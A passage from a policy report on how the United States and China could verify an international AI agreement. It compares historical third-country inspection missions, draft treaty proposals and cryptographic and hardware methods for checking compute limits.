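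No choice of inspectors would save the agreement if one government decided that it needed more computing power than the limit allowed. That government could accuse the other side of cheating and send the inspectors home, as the United Nations Command did in 1956. The best protection would be inspections that had already produced believable findings, because other governments could then judge whether the accusation was true.

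## Third-country monitors in Vietnam and Ukraine, and who could serve for AI

A year after the Korean armistice, the governments that negotiated an end to France's war in Vietnam also chose inspectors from other countries. This time they gave the chairman a casting vote.

The agreement of July 1954 divided Vietnam at the 17th parallel, with the communist Viet Minh in the north and the French in the south, until elections planned for 1956. Like the Korean armistice, it banned reinforcements and allowed each side only to replace worn-out weapons. The inspectors came from Western-allied Canada, communist Poland and non-aligned India, which chaired their commission.

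### India's casting vote

The *Agreement on the Cessation of Hostilities in Viet-Nam* (1954, "The World and Japan" Database) set the commission's rules. Each inspection team had equal numbers of officers from the three countries. Fixed teams worked at 14 points of entry, seven in each half of the country. Mobile teams could travel freely along the borders, the coast and the dividing line, but to go anywhere else they needed the agreement of the army in control there. They could also ask for documents and summon witnesses.

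Most recommendations needed only a majority, but findings on the most serious matters, such as one army entering the other's zone, had to be unanimous. If the members disagreed on one of these, they sent majority and minority reports to the governments that had met in Geneva.

The commission worked fairly well for a year. It helped the two armies exchange prisoners and hand over Hanoi, and an estimated 800,000 civilians moved south. *Supervising a Peace that Never Was* (Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert, 2023) collects the memories of Canadian diplomats who served there. Brendan Kelly explains in the introduction that both sides wanted the agreement to work at that stage. Both the French and the Viet Minh wanted French forces to leave.

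After that the commission struggled. The South Vietnamese government had never signed the agreement, and when France dissolved its command in 1956, only one of the two signatories remained. Si Taylor, a Canadian posted to Hanoi in 1955, recalls that civilian staff couldn't leave the city without permission. When the South complained about a political arrest in the North, Northern officials would say the prisoner was an arsonist, and the commission couldn't take the matter any further.

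Canadian diplomats had trouble remembering a single Polish vote against North Vietnam. A secret Polish cable from May 1963, *Ciphergram No. 7237* (Wilson Center Digital Archive), supports their account. It records talks in Hanoi that confirmed the principle of "not activating" the commission.

The Canadians were more disappointed in India, which they thought too willing to compromise when the evidence was against the North. Kelly suggests that India expected the Viet Minh to win and didn't want to provoke them. After its border war with China in 1962, India also wanted good relations with the Soviet Union, which supported Hanoi. This is a Canadian view, and North Vietnam had the opposite complaint. Another document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive contains the accusation that the Indian delegation was carrying out American policy, and records Hanoi's decision to restrict both the Indians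 and the Canadians.

Still, India's vote allowed the commission to reach a finding that an evenly split body would have blocked. In June 1962 it reported that North Vietnam had sent armed men and weapons into the South to attack the government there. It also found that American military aid to the South amounted to an alliance, which the agreement prohibited. Poland dissented, and India published a rebuttal. The commission had also protested to Saigon and Hanoi about blocked inspections, according to the U.S. Department of State. The report had no effect on the fighting. The next year India and Canada completed a legal study of the North's campaign in the South, but India would not agree to release it.

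Some of the Canadians also passed information about North Vietnam to the United States. Newspapers reported this in the 1960s, and government records in Canada Declassified's *Canadian Intelligence Activities in Vietnam* confirm Canadian intelligence work there. Unlike the spying charges against the Poles and Czechoslovaks in Korea, this case is documented. Kelly doubts that the information was worth much, because Hanoi tightly restricted the Canadians' movements. The United States didn't have to bribe or blackmail the Canadians, since their government was already an ally.

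### Why Canada left in 1973

The United States, North Vietnam, South Vietnam and the southern communists signed an agreement in Paris on 27 January 1973 that created a new commission. Canada and Poland stayed on, and Hungary and Indonesia joined. Its rules, set out in CVCE's *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (1973), were weaker than in 1954. Every report had to be unanimous. Members who disagreed could send their views to the parties, but these "shall not be considered as reports of the Commission".

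The inspectors' permanent posts were all in South Vietnam, at provincial towns, border crossings, ports and airfields. They could move around as their work "reasonably required", and a liaison officer from each side could accompany an investigation as long as this caused no delay. The four warring parties each paid 23 percent of the shared costs, and the four inspecting countries each paid 2 percent. An AI agreement could use the same formula so that neither rival would be the only one paying the inspectors.

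Canada doubted from the start that the commission would work. It had asked for full freedom of movement and a permanent political body to receive the reports, but it didn't get the political body. It therefore agreed to serve for only 60 days at first, and sent about 290 people. Its chief delegate, Michel Gauvin, responded to the unanimity rule with what he called an "open mouth policy", complaining in public when Poland and Hungary blocked investigations.

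In March, Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, told an American official that if anything kept the peace, it would be the great powers' leverage over Hanoi. The official answered that losing the commission's most effective member would be a disaster, according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*. Canada extended its stay but announced in May that it would leave by 31 July. Sharp said this was because the Vietnamese parties had shown no spirit of conciliation and the Poles and Hungarians were supporting one of them (Reuters, *Canadian External Affairs Minister Mitchell Sharp Announces Canada's Withdrawal*, 1973). Iran took Canada's place, and the war continued until North Vietnam won it in 1975.

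An AI inspectorate could easily avoid the unanimity rule. It would be harder to write an agreement that keeps a third country from leaving, as Canada did, because a third country has little reason to stay in a thankless job. It can leave when its voters lose patience, and the inspectors who care most about the truth may be the first to go.

### Russians and Americans in Ukraine

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 member states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States. In March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, all 57 agreed to send unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine. Most monitors worked in the east, where Ukrainian troops faced Russian-backed forces. The mission published daily reports in English, Ukrainian and Russian, so a member state couldn't suppress the monitors' findings as Poland and Hungary had done in Vietnam.

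Any OSCE member state could offer staff for the monitoring mission in Ukraine. On 7 February 2022, shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion, the mission had 689 monitors from 43 countries, including 56 Americans and 24 Russians. Including advisers and 478 locally hired staff, it employed 1,319 people, according to the OSCE's *Status Report* (2022).

Ukraine disliked having Russian monitors and sought to reduce their number. The mission responded by mixing nationalities. Its deputy head, Alexander Hug, told a briefing in Washington that patrols never consisted of a single nationality, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. IWPR, a nonprofit news organisation, judged that mixed patrols and other checks had kept the mission impartial. However, the German broadcaster ARD reported in 2018 that Russian intelligence had obtained confidential mission documents, including information about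 staff.

The monitors didn't patrol after dark, when most of the shooting happened, so they came to rely on drones and cameras. By April 2021 the mission had about 50 drones and 27 fixed cameras, which recorded most of the ceasefire violations, according to the Global Observatory (2021). The cameras could watch only a few places on a front line almost 500 kilometres long. The drones could cover more ground, but people shot at them or jammed them almost twice a week in the early years, according to Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka (2020). In the two weeks before 7 February 2022, the mission recorded 84 cases of jamming or probable jamming.

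The OSCE's members had promised the monitors safe access throughout Ukraine. But in 2020 alone, the monitors faced almost 850 restrictions on their movement, according to Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021). Most of the restrictions were in areas outside government control, where monitors also found 87 percent of the weapons that broke the withdrawal rules. On 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion, armed men threatened a patrol near Luhansk and took its drone equipment.

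Several governments also weakened the mission by recalling their citizens in February 2022 as the danger grew. Most of the international monitors were on loan from their states. Wolfgang Sporrer, a former mission official, told IWPR that the withdrawals were particularly harmful at that point because the mission might be the only impartial source if violence broke out.

All 57 OSCE members had to renew the mission's mandate regularly. On 31 March 2022 Russia refused, and four weeks later the OSCE (2022) announced that the mission would close. Either rival could therefore have ended the monitoring by withholding its vote. An AI agreement would do better to let inspections continue until a government formally withdrew and gave notice. A government could still expel the inspectors, but it would have to do so openly.

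Local staff suffered most. Russian and Russian-backed forces detained several Ukrainians who had worked for the mission and put some of them on trial for espionage, according to Vindobona's *Russia Hides Its Operations in Ukraine From the OSCE*. Three of those detained, Vadym Golda, Maksym Petrov and Dmytro Shabanov, were still in custody more than two years later, according to the UK government's *Russia must end the unlawful detention of our OSCE colleagues in Ukraine*. Their former colleagues argue that the mission's immunity covered local employees as well as foreigners, but it did not protect them in practice. Chinese interpreters or technicians who worked for an AI inspectorate would run a similar risk, as the Mintz Group's employees did, so the inspectorate should bring its own from abroad.

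### Who could inspect AI

A third-country AI inspector would need the skill to recognise a false training log, the trust of both the US and Chinese governments, and the ability to resist recruitment by either side's spies. The inspector's country should also be able to report a violation without losing access to chips or cloud services. Singapore, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates are natural candidates, because each has AI expertise and works with both the United States and China.

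Counting chips takes little special training, and any of the four could find people to do it. Reading training logs is much harder. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a language model, along with its training data and code. The Swiss engineers have thus trained a large model and did not have to keep their methods secret. But by the usual estimate the largest version took about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fiftieth as many as the example run in section 1, and the leading companies' logs would contain problems those engineers have never seen. The Emirates have trained their own Falcon models. India has far more software engineers than the other three, though many of the best work for American companies.

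Inspectors from Switzerland and Singapore look most acceptable to both governments. American and Chinese officials held their tariff talks in Geneva in May 2025. That spring, researchers from the two countries met in Singapore and agreed on priorities for AI safety research. Accepting a country's inspectors would require more trust than meeting there.

Singapore's membership in the network of government AI safety institutes could count against it in Beijing. Belfield suggests that an international AI agency with inspectors could grow out of that network. Its founding members included Singapore, the United States, Britain, Japan and several other American allies, but not China. China has already objected to exclusive groups in AI governance, so Beijing would probably find it easier to accept a Singaporean inspector it had helped to choose than one from an agency built by that network.

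India would have the most trouble with Beijing. In 2020 at least 24 soldiers died when Indian and Chinese troops fought on their disputed border, and India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. Relations have improved since, but India still has a stake in how strong China becomes. It also had a stake in Vietnam, where both sides came to doubt its neutrality.

No candidate is independent of American chips. Switzerland's Apertus model was trained on Nvidia hardware, which most large clusters outside China also use. The Emirates are the most exposed to American pressure. Their leading AI company, G42, removed Chinese equipment to satisfy Washington before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and American companies are helping to build a very large data center campus in Abu Dhabi. An Emirati inspector who reported an American violation could put that project at risk.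 Singapore depends on both countries. It buys American chips, and its national AI program has built a model on Alibaba's Qwen.

The agreement could reduce this pressure by guaranteeing the inspecting countries a supply of chips for as long as the agreement lasts, whatever their inspectors report. Congress might dislike the guarantee, and the US government could still punish a country in less visible ways. It may be safer to choose inspectors from countries that depend a little on both the United States and China than from countries that depend heavily on either one.

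Foreign intelligence services have already used a Swiss company and a Singaporean citizen. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged encryption machines to governments that trusted it partly because it was Swiss. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. Also in 2020, Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean, pleaded guilty in Washington to working for Chinese intelligence. He had set up a fake consultancy to find Americans with access to useful information. A passport from a neutral country gives little protection against spying, so inspectors would need background checks that both governments trusted.

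Switzerland does best on these tests, with Singapore close behind, while India would struggle to gain China's acceptance and the Emirates could not easily defy Washington. But neither Switzerland nor Singapore could easily staff an inspectorate alone. It would be better for the inspectorate to hire and pay individuals from many countries itself, as the chemical weapons inspectorate does. Governments then couldn't recall their citizens as several did from Ukraine, and a country that lost patience wouldn't leave a gap like the one Canada left in Vietnam.

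### The third country gets the secrets too

The main objection to third-country inspectors is that they would learn the same secrets as a rival's inspectors. An American company that doesn't want a Chinese engineer reading its training code may not want a Swiss engineer reading it either.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe the general problem as a tradeoff between transparency and security. The severity of the tradeoff depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the inspector learns beyond what the inspection is meant to check, and how much the other side could find out without an inspection. Their example is Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspections revealed about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The inspectors came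 from many countries, but this didn't reassure him.

A defender of third-country inspectors can reply that Switzerland could do less with the secrets than China could. This is a good argument when the secrets are training methods, because few countries have a cluster large enough to use an improved method at full scale. It is weaker for the Emirates, which have the money and will soon have the chips. It fails for model weights, which a country can use without a large cluster.

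The reply also conflicts with the need for skilled inspectors, because the engineers best able to spot a false log could also make the best use of what they read. An inspectorate that hired only people from countries without an AI industry would leak fewer secrets, but it would also miss more false logs.

A third country could also pass on the secrets its inspectors learned, as Canada did with what its staff saw in North Vietnam. A Swiss engineer who had inspected sites in both Texas and Hangzhou would be especially valuable to spies, because each government could hope to learn the other's secrets from the engineer. An American inspector in Hangzhou would learn only China's secrets, and Beijing could at least be sure they were going to Washington.

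The inspectorate could lower this risk by assigning a separate team to each country, with no inspector working in both. The teams would have to use identical methods, or each government would suspect that the team inspecting it was the stricter one. Each team would answer only the questions in the agreement, such as whether a cluster had exceeded its limit, and leave its notes at the site. The inspectors would still remember what they had read, so third-country inspectors are better suited to counting chips and checking records than to reading training code.

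## Proposals for American and Chinese inspectors working side by side

The United States and China could each send inspectors to the same site and require both teams to be satisfied, instead of relying on a third country. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that regards AI much smarter than people as a threat to human survival, has written a draft treaty on this principle. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out its fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They don't expect governments to sign the treaty soon and offer it as something to work toward.

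### Two approvals for one training run

The draft would stop companies from building more capable models until researchers know how to make them safe, which could take decades. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The example run in section 1 is about 350 times the limit, and even Switzerland's Apertus would exceed it. Companies could keep using their existing models and train them further with up to 10^23 operations. Runs below 10^22 operations would need no permission.

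Under this proposal, a company that wants to train a model using at least 10^22 operations, but less than the banned amount, must report the run in advance and hand over all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China then check on site that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Training can't start until both sides approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. The rule applies in every member country, so a laboratory in France would also need an American and a Chinese signature.

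An Executive Council oversees the system. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only when both agree. A technical body does the daily work, but either council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body, acting alone, can change the limits for 30 days.

Much of the inspection would be continuous. The owner of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared building, where inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic would track how the chips are used. If the technical body couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

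The United States and the Soviet Union accepted each other's inspectors under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile plant in Votkinsk, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah. They could check vehicles that came out but had no right to go inside, so they saw far less than an AI inspector who reads training code would.

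### Who the inspectors are and what they may take away

The draft doesn't require inspectors to be American or Chinese citizens. The people who approve training runs only have to represent their governments, so Beijing could send a Brazilian or even an American. The host has no stated right to reject a particular person for this work.

Under this draft, the accuser and the accused must both approve the team for a challenge inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars nationals of either state from such a team, but this draft would let an American search a Chinese site if Beijing accepted that person.

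Chinese and American staff would also work together outside the data centers. The two governments could place auditors permanently inside organisations that might do forbidden research, such as former AI laboratories. They could also interview researchers with an official from the researcher's own country in the room, much as Chinese regulators sit in on audit interviews.

To protect secrets, the draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices off the site. The technical body's staff would read code and data under supervision, and the host would log what they opened. At military and other sensitive sites, the body could rely more on automatic measurement and give foreign inspectors less access. The draft gives whistleblowers protection from prosecution and an offer of asylum, but it gives inspectors no immunity from arrest, which the American engineer in Hangzhou would want.

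Other articles weaken the protection of secrets. If the technical body asks, a company must give it copies of a model during and after training. When the company is further training a model it built before the agreement, such a copy is the whole model, which could be the best one an American company has. Article X requires the body to pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. Article XIII prevents governments from getting models they didn't train, unless the owner agrees. That probably protects the weights, but the article doesn't mention training code. American companies would want the conflict between the two articles resolved before they let anyone in.

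### How many inspections the rule could require

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, needs roughly a week to reach the level at which inspectors must approve a run. They assume that each H100 works at half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic, or about 0.989 × 10^15 operations a second:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 0.989 × 10^15) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

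Larger clusters get there much sooner.

| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 operations (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 operations (banned above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

At the largest sites, inspectors would be approving jobs that take less time to run than the first page of their code takes to read. A company could break the ban there within a few hours, so occasional visits couldn't enforce it. The draft therefore needs people or equipment on site all the time.

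The number of approvals depends on how many chips companies use for permitted training and how large the runs are. A single H100 takes 117 days to reach 10^22 operations. If companies around the world used 10,000 H100s for such runs all year, they could complete

10,000 × 365 ÷ 117 ≈ 31,200 runs.

That is only a tenth of the chips in the section 1 cluster. If an inspector needed two working days to review a run and worked 220 days a year, each country would need about 280 inspectors who could read training code. If the average run were ten times larger, there would be about 3,100 runs, and each country would need 28 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year.

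The draft would reduce the burden somewhat. The technical body could approve small changes to a run in advance and presume approval for safe uses such as medical technology. Owners of small clusters would have to move them into shared buildings, which would save inspectors travel but wouldn't reduce the number of runs.

Continuous presence would take more people. The draft doesn't say how many sites there would be, but Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) assembled a list of 775 data centers outside the United States for *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, which gives a rough idea of scale. Filling one post day and night takes about five people. If each country kept one post at 775 sites, the two would need 775 × 2 × 5 = 7,750 inspectors. By comparison, Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Most of the posts wouldn't require a researcher's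 skills, and cameras could cover the nights, but the two governments would still have to set up a very large organisation, and they have not yet exchanged any AI inspectors.

### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a plan that would give foreign visitors a narrower job. In its scenario, a deal between Washington and Beijing delays the arrival of superintelligence by ten years, to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The group puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

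Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains that the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centers that the other side's auditors could visit. Auditors would also work in chip factories to make sure new chips went to licensed sites. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

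A Chinese auditor in Texas would make sure that the monitoring equipment was installed and that nobody had tampered with it. The auditor would have no say over individual training runs, because each country would regulate its own companies. Developers would need another year or two to get the monitoring equipment ready.

The auditor would also have few algorithms to steal, because under Plan A companies would publish their models' architecture and training methods. Kokotajlo argues that this would help safety research and make dangerous practices easier to notice.

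Data centers that serve customers would stay private, according to 80,000 Hours. The LessWrong essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts this. It points out that the monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to what people type into AI models, in readable form, and that the plan limits how much of this traffic companies may handle without keeping records. A foreign auditor who checked the equipment would work very close to customers' data. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if companies kept no records of a much larger share of the traffic.

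### The Safe AI Forum's three approaches

Americans and others in the West wrote most of the detailed proposals for AI inspection. One exception is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese, American and European authors. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises talks between Chinese and Western scientists, published it on 24 November 2026. The paper examines how governments could turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check, but it doesn't draft a treaty. For example, nobody can check a promise to train models responsibly, so governments could instead promise to stay below 10^26 operations, which inspectors could check.

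The paper discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which would presumably expose a company to visitors in different ways. Oversight usually means that people examine records, question staff or test a model, so it would reveal the most. With a mathematical proof, a visitor might only need to confirm that the proof is valid. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Checks built into infrastructure would bring visitors to chips, cables and power meters, but could be done without showing them the code.

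Shih and colleagues see the approaches as complementary but caution that they are not equally mature. In the near future, governments that lack reliable proofs or devices would have to compensate by giving human inspectors more access. The first inspections could therefore be the most intrusive, at a time when the two sides trust each other least.

### Giving up the American lead

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their draft. They argue that racing to build superintelligence would be more dangerous still, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They don't think the United States could remove the danger by pausing alone, because they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

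Plan A's supporters expect China to sign because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. *Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Beijing sees it that way. It puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in areas including batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. A confident China might see no need for one of the most invasive agreements in history. The Plan A author answered that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

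That is probably right, but it means a deal always appeals more to the side that is behind, and the side that is ahead has to sign too. The reply about extinction persuades only people who accept the estimate of the risk. A president who wants few limits on AI, as Trump does, could read both proposals and see only that the United States would be giving up its lead.

### Leaking algorithms

Inspectors could still carry ideas home in their heads, because they would read all the code under the institute's draft. But the draft makes stolen ideas less useful by forbidding both large training runs and research into better training methods. A Chinese inspector who learned an American technique couldn't legally use it at scale in China.

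This protection lasts only as long as the agreement. A country that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but Scher and colleagues accept that this would be hard to enforce, citing North Korea's departure from the nuclear treaty. A country that left without giving up its chips would also still have the knowledge its inspectors had gained.

Plan A avoids leaks by publishing the methods, but for an American company this amounts to losing its secrets to everyone. The Chinese government might find openness even harder. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that the government is good at building infrastructure and directing companies but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to the military.

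In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter wanted to restrict research instead of publishing it, with Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that if a laboratory then found a much cheaper way to build superintelligence, both governments would know the method and each could use it in secret. The first commenter agreed that this would be very bad, but thought it better than letting the whole world have the method. Inspectors who read code can therefore spread dangerous knowledge to the two governments best able to exploit it. Neither proposal deals well with this risk, which is a strong reason to keep inspectors away from training code where a chip count or a measurement would do.

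### Letting one inspector stall the other's industry

Under the institute's draft, a Chinese inspector could hold up an American company by refusing to sign. The draft sets no deadline for a decision and doesn't require the inspector to give reasons. Suppose a looser agreement kept this rule but allowed runs as large as the one in section 1. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, a company whose 100,000 chips sat idle for a week while it waited for a signature would lose about $34 million.

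Scher and colleagues want to halt progress toward superintelligence, so it makes sense that they don't treat delay as a serious problem. By their standards, a wrongly refused training run does little harm. Companies could keep selling access to existing models without a signature for each use. The United States could also retaliate by refusing Chinese runs, which would discourage frivolous refusals, although the country with more training to do would lose more from such an exchange.

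Delays could also happen without ill will. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that many Chinese ministries and agencies have a stake in AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. A Chinese inspector in Texas might have to wait for several agencies to agree before signing anything.

Negotiators could prevent a single official from shutting companies down indefinitely. They could give inspectors a few days to object, treat silence as approval, and accept only objections on grounds listed in the agreement. Companies would still face some delay.

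Plan A creates a larger version of the same risk. Its chips would eventually carry software that lets either country stop them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that American chips would need regular "continue" messages from China to keep working. The plan also has the United States build new data centers in Mongolia and China build them in Canada, where the other country could destroy them without starting a war. The purpose is to keep both sides from cheating. Countries would keep adding chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, the new race would be faster than the old one.

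*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a government could use this power for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by stopping everyone's chips. A deadline for inspectors wouldn't help, because the threat works only if either side can act alone.

### Settling disputes

Under the institute's draft, an accused country must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't resolve the complaint, the accuser can take it to the council, which can order a challenge inspection. The host must then open the site within 24 hours. Each country can face at most 20 such inspections a year.

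But the council decides by consensus, and the United States and China are its only founding members. If Washington accused Beijing of hiding a cluster, Beijing could veto the inspection and presumably also any finding that it had broken the agreement. The procedure could therefore work well against any other country but would fail between the United States and China, the two that matter most. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an accused state can't stop a challenge inspection without the votes of many others.

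Scher and colleagues rely on other safeguards in case of a veto. Each government would keep its own intelligence effort and receive all of the technical body's information, so it would still be informed after a veto. It could then impose sanctions or, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb the data centers. Scher and colleagues hope that short deadlines would persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting, but governments would have little reason to wait for a ruling that the accused can block.

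Plan A has even less procedure. At one point in its scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough that American regulators consider dangerous. The president calls Xi, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The Plan A author replied that the group had debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better idea, and still thought the plan was better than no deal.

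A third country could be given a vote, as India was in Vietnam, but the critic doubts that either power would let another country decide. A more modest change would give each side the right to a few challenge inspections a year without the council's approval, so the other couldn't veto them, even if both still had to agree on what the results meant.

The two governments could also practise inspections before much depended on the results. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path from sharing information, to confidential yearly reports and advance notice of large training runs, to tests of inspection methods before any ban takes effect. If inspectors disagreed during a test, no company would have to stop work, and the negotiators would learn which disagreements a treaty had to settle.

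## Measuring devices in place of visiting inspectors

An American or Chinese inspector who has read training code can't be made to forget it. A computer could instead check the code, report whether the company had kept to a limit, and then have its memory erased while both governments watched. People would still have to visit data centers to install and check the equipment, but they would see much less.

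### From the data center to a yes or no

Harack and colleagues describe one such scheme in detail in their 2025 report from Oxford. It depends on cryptographic commitments, which are digital fingerprints of files, like the one for model weights in section 1. A company can hand over the fingerprint now, keep the file secret, and prove months later that it hasn't altered the file.

Suppose China wants to check the cluster in Texas. The scheme would work like this:

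1. Engineers from both countries examine the building and fit recorders to the cables that connect groups of chips.
2. The company trains its model as usual. The recorders save a full copy of the traffic for the company and calculate commitments to it. Only the commitments go to Beijing, and they reveal nothing about the model.
3. The company later encrypts the saved records, which means scrambling them so that only someone with the right digital key can read them. It sends them to a separate data center that both governments guard.
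4. Computers there unscramble the records, recalculate the commitments and compare them with those Beijing already holds. If they match, the company has sent the true records.
5. The computers test the records against the agreement's rules, using a program that both sides have read.
6. Both governments receive the verdict, which can be a plain yes or no, and the shared site deletes the records.

China can keep some of its test questions secret in step 5, so the scheme also protects an inspecting government that doesn't want to reveal what it knows about weapons.

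*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) would have the shared site repeat some of the work as well as examine the records. The site would load a saved copy of the model from a certain moment, run the declared code on the declared data, and check the result against the records. If the chips had been doing something else, the results wouldn't match. The company would commit to all its records before learning which ones the site will pick, so it couldn't correct only those.

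### How many samples are enough

Suppose a fraction f of the declared work is false, and the site re-runs n pieces at random. Each piece has a chance of 1 − f of being honest, so the chance that all of them are honest is (1 − f)^n. The chance of catching at least one false piece is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1 percent of the work is false and the site checks 300 pieces, the chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent.

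| Share of work that is false | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

IFP, a Washington think tank, compares such spot checks to tax audits, which deter cheating although the authorities don't examine every receipt.

A lower limit in the agreement would require much more checking. The example cluster in section 1 provides 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. A secret run of 10^24 operations, the level at which the draft treaty's ban begins, would use 0.29 percent of them, so the site would need a little over 1,000 samples for a 95 percent chance of catching it. If each sample covered 100 chip-hours, a shared site with 1,000 chips could re-run them all in about four days. A secret run of 10^26 operations would use 29 percent, so nine samples would be enough for the same chance.

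The formula assumes that re-running a false piece always exposes it. But chips can round numbers slightly differently each time, so the site has to allow small mismatches and may miss some false pieces. If re-running exposed only half of the false pieces, the site would need about twice as many samples. There also has to be a way to confirm that the company declared all its chip time, because the site can't sample work that isn't in the records.

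### A data center that both sides guard

The shared site would briefly hold secrets from the leading companies of both countries, making it a prime target for spies. Harack and colleagues would prefer to put it in a neutral country and let nothing in or out unless both sides agreed. Each side might also have the right to wipe or destroy the computers in an emergency. They think construction could start immediately, but they know of no public, reliable solution to the security problems. Without one, companies will have good reason to keep their records at home.

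IFP quotes estimates by the research organisation RAND that a highly secure data center would cost $37–50 million for a trial version and $277–345 million for a larger one. These estimates are only a rough guide because they are for a center that runs models for users. Even the larger version would cost far less than a leading training cluster.

A neutral host would learn much less than neutral inspectors would. Switzerland could guard the building without any Swiss engineer reading the records, which avoids the main objection to third-country inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest using several sites in different countries, so that no host could win concessions by threatening to close one.

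In one version of the scheme, the finished model stays locked with two digital keys, one from each side, so the company can't use it until the site has checked and approved it. But China could hold up an American product by withholding its key, just as a Chinese inspector could under the draft treaty by refusing to sign. A deadline would help only if the lock opened automatically when it passed.

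### Cameras, meters and chips

Other methods need less new equipment or put it in different places. The table's readiness estimates come mainly from Harack and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | Readiness | Main cost | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, seals and chip counts | Available now | Inspectors' time and travel | What the chips are computing |
| Limits on outside connections | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Ruling out some legitimate uses | Which model the chips are running |
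| Power meters and other sensors | Meters exist, but the analysis needs research | A trusted site to re-run work | Exactly which program ran |
| Network recorders | Perhaps months to build, longer to prove secure | Recorders across the cluster and a trusted site | What a model did with outside tools such as the internet |
| Security features in existing chips | Already in recent Nvidia chips | Replacing older chips | Whether the chip's maker is trustworthy |
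| New security hardware beside or inside chips | Under two years to design and test one add-on; several years for new chips | Fitting or replacing very large numbers of chips | Anything about chips that lack it |

A seal can be as simple as glitter glue, which an inspector puts on a chip or a cabinet and photographs. The specks settle in a random pattern that is very hard to copy, so a later photograph shows whether anyone has replaced the seal. Seals and cameras at the doors can together show that the declared chips are still in the building.

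Limits on outside connections can show a little more. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a chatbot's answers but not the heavy traffic needed for many groups to train one model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

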